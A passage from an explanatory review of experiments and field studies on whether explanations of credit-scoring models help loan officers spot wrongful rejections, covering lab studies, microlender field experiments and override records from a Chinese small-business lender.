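| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

The small gains on the wrong input data and all the losses on flawed logic are statistically significant, but the differences on the two correct decisions are not. People who saw more of the algorithm's logic better understood which feature mattered most, but were worse at noticing that the logic was flawed.

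The last two groups differed only in whether they saw the rule, so comparing them isolates its effect. Adding the rule reduced the share who challenged the rejection from 95% to 93% when an input was wrong, from 71% to 59% when the decision relied on one feature, and from 36% to 31% when it ignored income. In the income case, participants who saw the rule challenged the rejection least often, even though the rule showed how narrowly it applied. It covered people who were using more than 78% of their limit and had paid off no more than 2% of their credit, and the applicant stood at 80% and 2%.

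### Why more explanation led to worse judgement

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses that their experiment wasn't designed to test. The first is that, in the case with wrong input data, the false entry was easier to spot on the feature list because the list had one line and the data overview had six. If this is right, the list's advantage could disappear for a credit model that uses dozens of features.

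The second hypothesis is that people who see the algorithm's logic check whether the algorithm followed it, and forget to ask whether the logic makes sense. Someone who reads that a debt collection account leads to rejection, and sees that the applicant has one, may consider the matter settled. This hypothesis fits well with the finding that adding the rule did harm, because both groups had the same facts about the applicant.

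The comparison between the feature list and the data overview is harder to interpret, because only the overview put the income of £180,000 next to the average of £43,166. The other groups could find the income in the profile but not in the lender's message. They may have done worse because they missed the gap between the income and the average, whatever they thought of the logic.

The list also differed from the attributions a loan officer would see. It used words instead of numbers and left out every feature that the tree hadn't used for this applicant. SHAP would have been less one-sided. The tree uses late payments when an applicant has no debt collection accounts, so SHAP would have counted this applicant's clean payment record in their favour. People might have challenged the rejection more often if they had seen that.

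The high success rate on wrong input data is a poor guide to how well officers would do. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces the messages, which gave the same feature list for the applicant with a false debt collection account and the one with a real account. Both lists showed one account as the most important feature and as lowering the chance of approval. Participants could tell the two cases apart only because they had a profile they knew to be true. Real applicants also usually know whether a debt collector has pursued them, but an officer has only the file until somebody checks it.

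A different weakness of the flawed-logic cases is that the applicants were invented and never borrowed any money. The researchers counted a rejection as mistaken if it disagreed with their own prediction. About half of the overview group accepted the rejection of the person with the £280,000 income, and some careful officers might do the same for someone who pays late and has nearly exhausted a £2,000 card.

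According to their annex, Belton and colleagues measured confidence by asking people how confident they would feel about disagreeing with a decision if they thought it was wrong. They didn't ask how sure people were that they had judged correctly, so the result may not show the gap the paper describes between how well people thought they could judge the algorithm's decisions and how well they did. A person can be ready to contest a wrong decision and still fail to recognise one. Even so, a lender that chose its explanation by asking people whether they had enough information would pick the version with the rule, which led to the worst judgements.

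### When people would rather not see the explanation

Everyone in the FCA experiment received an explanation, but at work people can often choose whether to open one. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied this choice with non-professionals and real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. The registered plan, Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), was to recruit 2,500 people through Prolific to act as loan officers, knowing that the lender might carry out their decision.

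Each participant considered two unemployed borrowers, one whom an AI had rated low risk and one whom it had rated high risk. Some participants had to see an explanation, some could not, and others could choose whether to see one. One version of the explanation used SHAP to show how financial features had contributed to the high-risk rating, and another also showed contributions from race and gender. According to Altiorem's summary of the study, *Preference for explainable AI*, one group of participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while the other received $1 if the loan was repaid.

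When the explanation showed that the AI had penalised a borrower for being non-White or female, participants overrode it more often, which here meant treating the two borrowers equally. Altiorem puts the increase at 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. The effect was the same after Chan controlled for how accurate participants expected the AI's predictions to be, so doubts about accuracy do not explain the increase.

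We can therefore learn little about wrongful rejections from these overrides. Participants may have been right to object to the reason for the rating, but they had no new evidence that the high-risk borrower would repay. An officer might have good grounds to stop a decision that penalises someone for race without being any better at identifying applicants who would repay.

Many people preferred not to know the reason. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, an article about the study, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the risk ratings but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were keener than the others to see the ratings and less keen to see the explanation. In a condition that drew attention to checking for fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip it. The gap almost vanished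 when Chan replaced race and gender with arbitrary details. (The plan mentions whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even.)

Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance: people who stood to gain from the AI's recommendation avoided a fact that would have made them uncomfortable following it. Other participants could pay to reduce a decision maker's bonus, and Altiorem reports that they imposed 51% higher penalties on people who had chosen not to find out. If a lender pays its officers for repayment and shows explanations only on request, few officers may request them.

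### An explanation that needs a second fact

Chan's second experiment removed fairness from the task and is closer to the loan officer's problem. Participants had to predict whether a past borrower had repaid. The AI had labelled the loan high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment, and participants could buy an explanation that showed whether the gap was the reason. They named the most they would pay, and a random draw then set the price. They bought the explanation at that price if it was no higher than their maximum, so nobody could gain by understating what it was worth to them.

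Participants then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the two years studying full-time for a professional certificate, and they again named a price for the explanation. It should now have been worth more, as a small made-up example can show.

Suppose a model labels 100 applicants high risk, and all of them have a two-year gap. For 50 of them, the gap is the reason for the label. The other 50 have heavy debts that the officer can't see, and the model would have labeled them high risk even without the gap. An officer who doesn't know what caused the gaps can expect 35% of each group to default. If the officer's cutoff is a 20% chance of default, the officer will reject all 100 applicants, with or without an explanation of the labels.

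Now the officer learns that all 100 applicants spent the gap on a certificate, and that people who did so default only 10% of the time if they have no heavy debts. The 50 with heavy debts still default 35% of the time. The average default rate is 22.5%, so lending to everyone would still lose money. But an officer who also knows the reason for each label can approve the 50 without heavy debts, of whom 45 will repay and 5 will default. At the four-to-one costs assumed earlier, that brings in 45 units and loses 20. The explanation is now worth 25 units because it shows which applicants the officer should approve in light of the certificate.

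By contrast, the price Chan's participants were willing to pay fell by 25.6% after they learned about the certificate, as though one piece of information made the other unnecessary. The price rose, by 23.7%, only when the experiment included an explanation of how the two pieces fit together.

This is probably the best case yet for showing officers a feature attribution. The explanation made people's predictions more accurate when they combined it with something they knew and the model didn't. This result is consistent with the proof that an ideal decision maker gains nothing from an explanation, since an ideal decision maker who could see the debts wouldn't need one. But an officer would have to know that the label depended on the gap, and a large SHAP contribution doesn't establish that. The officer could find out by removing the gap in a what-if query and checking whether the label changes.

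### Explanations that change what people believe

An officer sees thousands of explanations over a career, and they may affect how the officer thinks about credit in general. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021) looked for such an effect in an investment game with 607 people from Prolific. In each round, participants could keep 10 units of money or invest them with a borrower. They ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise, so investing paid off on average only if the chance of repayment was above 50%.

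The borrowers were people from an earlier study who had already decided whether they would repay. Investors saw ten of their characteristics, including patience, competitiveness, agreeableness, gender and whether they had older siblings. The investors first made ten decisions on their own, then made 20 with predictions from a model that was right about 70% of the time, and then judged the first ten borrowers again without the model. During the 20 decisions with the model, 301 investors also saw LIME weights as green and red bars, while the other 306 saw only the prediction. Nobody learned how their decisions turned out until the end. Investors earned $5.52 on average, including a fixed fee of $4.

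People who saw the LIME bars were 5.2 percentage points less likely to follow a prediction that a borrower would repay. They also weighted borrowers' characteristics more like the model did. LIME showed competitiveness as the most important characteristic, and its influence on investment decisions grew by 7.9 points for each standard deviation. The influence of gender grew by 4.9 points and that of patience by 3.9, while the influence of agreeableness, which LIME showed as fairly unimportant, fell by 4.7. As a result, people who saw explanations became less willing to invest in competitive, impatient men, even those who seemed warm and considerate.

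Predicting that a borrower will repay amounts to recommending approval. The explanations therefore made people more selective about borrowers the model predicted would repay, which would not help an officer identify good applicants whom the model wrongly rejects.

The published version, *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), adds an experiment in which 153 experts from the real estate industry estimated listing prices for German apartments, with SHAP in place of LIME. The two experiments had consistent results. Explanations changed how people used the information they had, and part of the change lasted and spread to related decisions. The lasting change was uneven because of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what fits one's existing beliefs and discount what doesn't. An officer who already sees employment gaps as a bad sign would take a red bar next to one as proof, and might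 pay little attention to a green bar.

This is a problem for the usual argument that officers can check a model against their own knowledge of lending, because the check works only if that knowledge is at least partly independent of the model. An officer who has learned from months of bar charts how the model weighs each feature will find its reasons more and more sensible, including the mistaken ones.

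### Loan professionals and simpler signals

Experiments with people who work in lending are rarer. Bnaya Dreyfuss and Ruru Hoong, economists at Harvard, have run them with loan underwriters, the staff who assess applications. These experiments varied the form of the AI's prediction and did not include explanations of it. In the first, registered as *Coarsening Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2024), some participants saw a probability, some saw a signal with only two values, and some saw no prediction.

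The experiment found that a signal with two values could improve decisions, even though it contains less information than a probability. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, attribute this to human biases in using the AI's predictions. For example, an underwriter who sees a default risk of 25% may approve the loan, thinking that three in four such borrowers will repay. If a default loses four times what a repaid loan earns, 100 such loans earn 75 units and lose 100. A "high risk" signal for any risk above 20% might prevent this mistake.

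Despite this gain, the two-valued signal hides information that people need when considering an override. Someone who has learned of a signed job contract, for example, needs to know whether the model's estimate was 22% or 60%. In *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) planned a second experiment, with 200 to 300 underwriters, loan officers and loan processors, that adapts the threshold to each person's past decisions. Its main outcome is whether approving or denying the loan turned out to be correct. This is the outcome an officer cares about, but because of selective labels, researchers can observe it only for applicants whom some lender approved.

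The evidence on explanations for experienced evaluators comes from outside credit. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes research from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes what appears to be the same experiment. It reports that simple recommendations to pass or reject a proposal brought the evaluators closer to the verdicts of four experts, but that adding an explanation written by a language model eliminated the improvement.

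The explanations had the most effect when the AI recommended rejection. They made the evaluators more likely to reject proposals, so fewer weak ones passed but substantially more good ones failed. In lending, the good proposals that failed would correspond to wrongful rejections. The comparison is limited, though, because a language model's paragraph can contain an argument and a chart with four bars can't. The four experts' opinion is also a less objective standard than whether somebody repaid a loan.

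### Agreement, trust and caught mistakes

Agreement, trust and catching wrongful rejections are separate outcomes, though people who write about these experiments often treat them as one. Agreement is how often someone follows the model. Trust is an attitude, such as how reliable a person thinks the model is. Catching wrongful rejections means approving good applicants whom the model would have turned away. An explanation can change any one of these without changing the others.

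Take again the 100 applicants with a 35% probability of default, 20 of whom have signed contracts for better jobs. Here is how four officers would fare at the same four-to-one costs:

| What the officer does | Agreement with the model | Wrongful rejections caught | Defaults let in | Result in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every rejection | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approves 20 at random | 80% | 13 | 7 | −15 |
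| Approves the 20 with contracts | 80% | 17 | 3 | +5 |
| Approves everyone | 0% | 65 | 35 | −75 |

The second and third officers agree with the model equally often and could trust it equally, but only one of them improves on its decisions. The last officer catches every wrongful rejection but loses the most money. A study therefore has to count defaults as well as the good applicants who are approved.

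*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates reliance, which it defines as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, from the person's difficulty in telling cases apart and forming accurate beliefs about them. This distinction helps interpret the FCA results. If the rule had simply made people more deferential, they should also have accepted the correct rejection more often. They didn't, but 94% of the overview group accepted it, so there was almost no room for an increase. We can't tell from this experiment whether the rule would have helped with correct rejections that looked doubtful.

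Researchers use the word over-reliance for accepting wrong advice and under-reliance for rejecting correct advice. In lending, how much over-reliance a study finds depends on what it counts as wrong. Judged by who would have repaid, the first officer in the table over-relied on the model 65 times. Judged by what the record warranted, that officer never did. The experiments differ in what they counted:

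| Experiment | Participants | What varied | What made a decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belton and colleagues | Lay adults | Kind of explanation | The researchers' prediction for an invented applicant |
| Chan, first experiment | Lay adults | Explanation, pay, borrower details | Nothing; it counted overrides and choices to look |
| Chan, second experiment | Lay adults | Private information, guidance | Whether a past borrower had repaid |
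| Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, game | Lay adults | LIME bars or none | Whether the borrower had decided to repay |
| Hoong and Dreyfuss | Mostly loan staff | Form of the AI's signal | Whether the decision proved correct |

Only the first of these experiments directly compares explanations by how many mistaken rejections people challenge, and its applicants were invented. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz had real repayment decisions, but they studied how people weighed information and what those people believed. They measured trust separately, by paying participants for a good guess at how often the model had been right.

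Explanations and other aids have a mixed record in other fields too. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and resisted it when it was wrong. The aids helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Raees and Papangelis also warn that a rise in trust doesn't show that people have become better at telling good advice from bad. Participants in 20 of the 22 studies were novices.

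### Lay participants and low stakes

It is unclear which way the results would shift with loan officers. An officer knows more about what predicts default than someone from an online panel, and might see that a single debt collection account is a poor reason to turn away a high earner. But an officer may also have worked under that rule for years and consider it normal. Explanations swayed the real estate experts and the innovation evaluators despite their experience.

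The payments in these experiments matter as much as the participants, because they differ from a loan officer's incentives. The FCA paid participants the same for correctly challenging a decision as for correctly accepting one. An officer who overrides the model can expect questions if the borrower defaults, but faces none for leaving a good applicant rejected. Officers could therefore spot as many mistakes as the FCA's participants did but act on far fewer. Chan's experiment used real loans, but its participants risked no more than a dollar and did not have to justify their decisions to a manager.

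Participants in the FCA experiment also knew to look for errors, and three of the four rejections they saw were mistaken. An officer working through a long queue in which most records warrant rejection has less reason to stay alert. Experiments inside lending firms, such as the one that ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes, can study evaluators under more realistic conditions.

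For overrides, the most important limitation of these credit experiments is that participants couldn't contact the applicants. They judged what was on the screen, and in Chan's second experiment they received the information about the certificate without asking for it. A loan officer who sees "late payment" at the top of a list can ask the applicant what happened that month. None of these experiments measured whether a list of features leads people to ask better questions, or whether the answers help them find applicants who would repay.

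## Field experiments with loan evaluators

Two field experiments at lending firms provide the strongest evidence that explanations can help people improve on a credit model. In both, the benefit seems to have depended on how much other information about the applicant the evaluators could see.

### Deciding before and after the recommendation

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, had evaluators and an algorithm assess loan applications under four conditions, which varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. According to Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, the evaluators first decided alone, then received the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. This let the researchers compare the evaluator's initial decision, the algorithm's decision and the final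 decision for the same application.

In all four conditions, the final decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone, according to the journal editors' *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*. The researchers counted both right approvals and right denials, so an evaluator could not do well just by rejecting more people.

Accounts differ somewhat on what the rationale contributed. According to Lu's page, showing it reduced the gain from working together when information was limited and increased it when information was rich. The published abstract says only that the gain varied across the four conditions, so the page may describe an earlier version of the analysis. Lu told ASU News that evaluators who saw the rationale did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but chose their overrides better.

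None of these accounts gives the number of evaluators or applications, the form of the rationale, or the approval and default rates in each condition. They support the claim that the evaluators improved on the algorithm but don't show by how much.

Lu told ASU News that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the improvement came from a fairly small set of cases. Too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. For example, if an algorithm gets 900 of 1,000 applications right, an evaluator who overrides it 30 times and is right 20 times raises the total to 910. One who overrides it 200 times and is right 70 times lowers it to 840. A higher total doesn't guarantee more profit, because a default costs the lender more than a repaid loan earns.

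### When the algorithm's reasons conflict

Evaluators were more likely to override the algorithm at the right time when they noticed what Wang, Zhang and Lu call self-contradiction. Lu says in the interview that this happens when the factors the algorithm highlights appear inconsistent with one another. Self-contradiction must be a matter of degree, because Lu's page refers to its "level", but the researchers don't explain how they calculated it on the page, in the abstract or in the interview.

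The logistic model from the earlier example can illustrate the idea. Suppose a second applicant has two late payments, uses 80% of the card limit, has a 16-year credit history and earns 54,000. This applicant gets the same 35% probability of default as the first, but for more mixed reasons:

| Feature | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| Card utilisation | +0.7 | +0.8 |
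| Length of credit history | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Annual income | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Total | +1.6 | +1.6 |

One simple measure of conflict is the share of the total absolute contribution that favours approval. This is 0.3 out of 2.2, or 14%, for the first applicant and 1.1 out of 3.8, or 29%, for the second. This measure is only an illustration, and the researchers may have used a quite different one.

The second list is logically consistent. A model that adds up contributions will often have some that favor approval and some that favor rejection, and the total can still be right. Whether mixed lists go with more mistakes depends on the model and the borrowers. In this experiment, mixed lists made evaluators more likely to disagree, and those disagreements were more likely to improve the decision.

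By contrast, differences between how the evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but not to better results. This fits the view of Freiesleben and colleagues that a clash with an officer's intuitions is weak evidence of a wrong rejection. Wang, Zhang and Lu's results suggest that officers do better to look for conflict among the reasons given for the model's decision than to override it whenever they would have weighed the facts differently.

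### Counting wrongful rejections

Lu told ASU News that the evaluators' disagreements reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who defaulted. The interview gives no figures for this result. If the evaluators changed only a few decisions, the experiment might have missed a modest increase in defaults.

To count wrongful rejections, the researchers needed to know whether people the evaluators rejected would have repaid, and selective labels normally make this impossible. The published abstract and Lu's accounts don't explain how they found out. A lender could approve everyone during the experiment and only record the evaluators' decisions, which would be reliable but expensive. Evaluators could instead judge old applications from people who had already borrowed, which would be cheaper but leave out anyone the lender had turned away. Researchers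 could also estimate the missing outcomes with another model, but then an evaluator would be scored as correct for agreeing with that model, whether or not the applicant would have repaid.

### Twelve facts or seventy

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) ran a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information evaluators had, whether evaluators worked with a machine, and whether the machine explained its decisions. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025), an article based on an interview with Lu, adds that the company operated in China.

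With limited information, evaluators saw 12 items that lenders commonly use, such as income, home ownership and payment history at other microlenders. With extensive information, they saw about 60 more. These included purchases of alcohol and tobacco, phone use, spending on online gaming cards, and how often the applicant visited places such as malls and hospitals. The article reports these default rates:

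| Who made the decisions | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Company before it introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Evaluators alone, extensive information | 10.6% |
| Machine alone, extensive information | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with machine explanations, extensive information | 3.1% |

When evaluators had only 12 items of information, explanations lowered the default rate by 2.5% (apparently percentage points) compared with evaluators working alone. The abstract of *1 + 1 > 2?* instead compares evaluators with the machine, and reports that they added nothing when they had only explanations or only extensive information. Both results can be true, because explanations could improve evaluators' decisions without making them better than the machine's. Only evaluators with both explanations and extensive information had a lower default rate than the machine alone.

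Neither the article nor the abstract gives the default rate for evaluators who had extensive information and the machine's recommendation but no explanation. That figure would show how much the explanation contributed to the fall from 5.2% to 3.1%. They also omit the number of evaluators and applications, and the share of applicants approved in each condition.

The missing approval rates matter because a lender can lower its default rate by rejecting more applicants. Suppose the machine approves 1,000 applicants, 52 of whom would default, and evaluators then reject 100 of those approved, including 24 who would default. The default rate among the remaining 900 falls to 3.1%, as in the table, but the evaluators have wrongly rejected 76 good applicants and reversed none of the machine's rejections. The lender still gains, because it avoids losses of 96 units and gives up only 76. The lower default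 rate is therefore good evidence that evaluators helped the lender, but not that they found good applicants among those the machine rejected.

### Thinking again

Lu and Zhang attribute the gain to what they call active rethinking. Drawing on theories that distinguish quick, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, they expected both a large amount of information and an explanation to push evaluators towards the slower kind. They report that evaluators connected newly prominent features with overlooked ones, and could use these connections to correct the machine's mistakes.

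Suppose, for example, that a machine counts frequent late-night visits to a mall against an applicant. The explanation draws the evaluator's attention to the visits. The evaluator sees that they fall on the same five nights every week and that the applicant has a steady income, and concludes that the applicant works there. An evaluator with only 12 items might not have had the other details needed to interpret the visits.

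According to Lu and Zhang's summary, people can contribute most in cases whose features form no clear pattern, and machines should handle the borderline ones. This sounds similar to overriding an algorithm when its reasons conflict. It differs from the common idea that officers should concentrate on applicants near the cutoff, where a mistake usually costs the lender little.

Some of the gain may have come from evaluators thinking more carefully in general, rather than from the content of the explanations. Lu's page describes another microlending experiment, by Ware, Lu and colleagues, in which evaluators guided to consider the borrower's perspective and circumstances deliberated more and made more accurate decisions. Highlighting random words also helped people in the hotel-review experiment described earlier. A similar control that gave evaluators randomly chosen features would show how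 much the machine's actual reasons matter.

Rethinking also reduced the gap between men and women. The machine relied heavily on online gaming, which is more common among men, and evaluators who saw explanations tended to reduce the resulting bias. The W. P. Carey School of Business article doesn't say whether gaming counted for or against an applicant, or how large the gap was.

A smaller gap could mean that evaluators recognised gaming as a poor guide to repayment, but they might also have had a bias that offset the machine's. Hu, Huang, Li and Lu found in *Human-Algorithmic Bias*, which Lu's research page summarises, that human evaluators in microlending favoured women. If the machine favoured men, evaluators with that bias would shrink the gap without understanding the machine's mistake. The reported increase in accuracy makes it less likely that bias alone explains the smaller gap. To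 tell, we would need to know how many good applicants of each sex the evaluators approved.

### One research group, perhaps one lender

The experiments have similar designs and results but are not independent confirmations. Lu and Zhang worked on both, and both papers list the same grant from the National Natural Science Foundation of China. Wang, Zhang and Lu cite the other experiment as a separate paper. It is unclear from the abstracts and Lu's accounts whether the two used the same company, evaluators or loan data. Until researchers find the same pattern at another lender, it is safer to treat the two papers as one body of evidence.

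### How the gains fit the theory

An explanation that is provably worthless to an ideal decision maker could still help real evaluators, because they can't know the default rate for every possible record. Even if each of 70 items had only two possible values, there would be more than a billion trillion different records.

It is more surprising that evaluators improved on the machine, which also had the extensive data. They must have corrected mistakes in how the machine used the data, or known something the data didn't contain. Lu and Zhang's account of overlooked features mainly supports the first explanation.

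Suppose a model gives each of 100 rejected applicants a 35% probability of default, and 20 of them have conflicting reasons. Three of these 20 would default, as would 32 of the other 80. The 35% estimate is accurate for the whole group but too high for the 20, whose default rate is 15%. If an evaluator approves those 20, the lender earns 17 units from those who repay and loses 12 on those who default. An ideal officer would already know the 15% rate and wouldn't need to see the reasons.

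The numbers are the same as in the earlier example of applicants with signed job contracts. But a contract is a new fact, while the conflict among the reasons comes from the record and the model. The lender could therefore calculate the conflict for every applicant and correct the model, and evaluators would lose this advantage. The conflict also doesn't prove that any one rejection is wrong, since three of the 20 would default, and it can't distinguish between people whose records are identical.

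For those people, the officer needs soft information and has to know whether the model already accounts for it. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), whose work the editors of the special issue summarise, found in three demand-forecasting experiments that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. An officer who puts the risk at 15% when the model's estimate is 35% might always settle on 25%. That is too high if the officer has seen a job contract that isn't in the model's data, and too low if the officer is counting a high income a second time.

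Telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced this problem. A feature attribution contains that information only if it lists every feature. An officer who sees just the top four features can't tell whether the model excludes some other fact or gives it a small weight.

A list of attributions may also help an officer decide what to ask. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* found that a machine-learning model used recorded data much better than loan officers did, but that the officers used striking figures, such as large jumps in cash flow, to decide where to look for soft information. A large bar next to "late payment" might prompt a question in the same way. But the officers were responding to the figures themselves, so the study doesn't show that attributions lead to better questions.

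### Other lenders and newer models

An officer who sees only a short credit file is closer to the evaluators with 12 items than to those with 70. Lu and Zhang's results give no reason to expect that explanations will help such an officer make better decisions than the model. Lu's description of the other experiment suggests that explanations could even reduce the benefit of involving a person.

Some lenders' staff may not improve on an algorithm's decisions. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) compared an algorithm with the human process in a randomised experiment in US-style underwriting for car loans. The algorithm's loans had 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates, although the two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. The experiment did not test explanations, but it shows how much an officer may have to improve before overriding the algorithm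 is likely to help.

Officers could have fewer mistakes to find in newer models. Submissions for the special issue containing Wang, Zhang and Lu's paper closed in December 2022, so their original experiment probably used a model from that year or earlier. A model that captures more of the ways features combine might no longer make the errors that conflicting reasons exposed. Some models also use far more data than anyone could read. *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a study of small-business lending, describes one with 20,000 variables and suggests that so much data may reduce the value of the soft information officers collect. An explanation of such a model could still point to an unusual entry, but an evaluator couldn't search the rest of the record for related facts, as Lu and Zhang's evaluators did.

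Language models are also changing the applications that evaluators read. In *From Signal to Noise*, another experiment described on Lu's research page, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, and the researchers varied the share written with a language model's help from none to 75%. When the share was 15% to 30%, evaluators made better decisions about qualified borrowers and defaults did not change. At 60% to 75%, the applications sounded so alike that evaluators found it harder to tell borrowers apart. They put in less effort and became more reluctant to approve loans, but the loans they approved performed worse overall.

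## Override records and staff accounts from lenders

When loan officers can overrule a model, the lender's files contain the model's recommendation, the officer's decision and, for approved loans, how the loan turned out. These files cover thousands of real decisions by people whose pay partly depends on them. But officers don't choose at random which recommendations to overrule, and the files can't show what would have happened if they had followed the model.

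*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies 18,490 loans that a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, approved in 2024. The lender's officers see a model's recommendation and then make the final decision.

### Why the lender brought officers back

Officers made all the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and the model made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back for two reasons. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the model could no longer offset a high risk of default with a higher rate. Competition was also pushing the company to lend to a wider range of small businesses, for which it thought soft information would matter more. It hired experienced officers from other lenders.

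The model uses what the applicant submits and more than 20,000 other variables. Its report to the officer recommends approval or rejection and, in either case, an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company assigns each application to an officer at random. The officer meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the customer officer, the employee who helped prepare the application. The officer then decides, and must write down the reasons and any new information from the meeting.

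### Most approvals went against the model

The model had recommended rejection for 60.9% of the loans that officers approved. Officers also set a higher average credit limit than the model (161,846 yuan versus 126,947) and charged lower interest (14.5% versus 18.2%).

The 60.9%, about 11,260 loans, is a share of approvals, so it doesn't show how often officers overturned the model's rejections. That rate would be 56% if the model had rejected 20,000 applicants, but only 11% if it had rejected 100,000. The data cover only approved loans, so they don't show how many applicants the model rejected.

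They do allow a rough minimum for the number of good applicants the officers found. Chen and colleagues ran one check that excluded loans in default, which left 15,513, so 2,977 loans had defaulted. Even if the model had recommended rejecting all those borrowers, about 74% of the loans made against its advice, or roughly 8,280, did not default.

The overrides avoided many wrongful rejections, but random approvals would also have included many good applicants, so this isn't evidence that the officers chose well. Because of selective labels, we can't measure their skill from these data. The overrides may also have been unprofitable. At the four-to-one costs assumed earlier, a group with a 26% default rate, the highest these figures allow, loses money.

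### Profit on a hypothetical loan

To estimate what the officers contributed, Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each loan with the profit on a hypothetical loan to the same borrower on the model's terms. They assumed the borrower would have drawn credit in proportion to the limit and repaid or defaulted just as on the actual loan. They then divided the difference in profit by the amount actually lent.

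In their example, the model recommends a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer grants 200,000 at 13.8%. The client borrows 100,000 and repays, which earns the company 5,933 yuan. They assume that under the model's limit, which is half the officer's, the client would have borrowed 50,000, for a profit of 3,491 yuan. The officer's contribution is the difference of 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the actual loan.

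But the client borrowed no more than the model's limit would have allowed. If the client had borrowed the same 100,000 yuan on the model's terms, the profit would have been about 6,982 yuan, and the officer would have cost the company roughly 1% of the loan by charging less interest.

On average, officers raised profit by 0.209% of the amount lent, or about 209 yuan on a loan of 100,000. They raised profit on 57% of loans and lowered it on 43%. The paper's December 2025 draft instead reported an average loss of 0.495%, with officers raising profit on only 52% of loans.

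The officers' actual profit was 13,153 yuan per loan in both versions. The main change was to the hypothetical interest rate on loans the model had rejected. The draft used the model's recommended rate, which was often very high to make up for the risk. Borrowers might have refused to pay it, so the April 2026 version uses the average rate on loans approved in the previous month. This lowered the average hypothetical profit from 13,377 yuan, which was above the officers' actual profit, to 12,109, which is below it. The revised rate is more realistic, but the result is weak evidence that officers helped because it depends on this one assumption.

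In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a conference discussion of the paper of the same title, Liu (2026) argues that the assumption about defaults is a more serious problem. A larger or longer loan can cause a default that a smaller one would have avoided, yet the calculation assumes that the hypothetical borrower defaults too. Liu points out that this treats the model's recommendations as if they contained no further information about default risk.

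For loans the model had rejected, the assumption greatly understates the cost of a bad override. Suppose an officer overrules a rejection and grants twice the limit in the model's report, and the client borrows 100,000 yuan and defaults, losing the company 60,000. The hypothetical loan is half as large and loses about 30,000, so the override appears to cost 30,000. If the officer had accepted the rejection, the company would have lost nothing on this client. Chen and colleagues reasonably argue that the company would have lent the money to somebody else, but that borrower would probably not have defaulted at the same moment.

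Their check without the defaulted loans gives broadly similar results about when officers do better or worse. But it can't resolve Liu's objection, because it excludes the loans on which overrides did the most damage.

### Soft information, personal ties and fatigue

Chen and colleagues were more interested in why officers' contributions varied so much. They identified soft information, such as a son's promise to help with interest payments, from the officers' written comments. They identified personal ties, pressure and tiredness from company records. For each circumstance, the table shows the difference in the officers' contribution between loans with that circumstance and other loans, in percentage points of the amount lent. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

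| Circumstance | All of 2024 | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long comment by the officer | +0.37 | (+0.26) | +0.48 |
| Comment on business prospects | +0.22 | (+0.02) | +0.47 |
| Support from the borrower's family | +0.46 | (+0.20) | +0.79 |
| Explanation of a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | +0.22 | +0.27 | (+0.15) |
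| Officer and borrower from the same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | (−0.31) |
| Customer officer in a remote area | −0.60 | −0.88 | (−0.20) |
| Officer behind colleagues in approvals | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asks for documents the model has processed | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Busiest hours of the day | −0.23 | (0.00) | −0.60 |
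| Just before or after a public holiday | −0.39 | (−0.22) | −0.85 |

Soft information was associated with better decisions, but personal ties and pressure to approve were associated with larger losses. The company assigns applications at random, so officers could not choose applicants from their own province, but they could still be more lenient when assigned one.

Approvals counted towards officers' bonuses, and a screen in the meeting room showed everyone's progress in real time. Officers tended to make worse decisions when they had approved fewer loans by that point in the day than their colleagues usually had the week before. At this company, officers therefore had an incentive to approve too many applicants rather than to let rejections stand.

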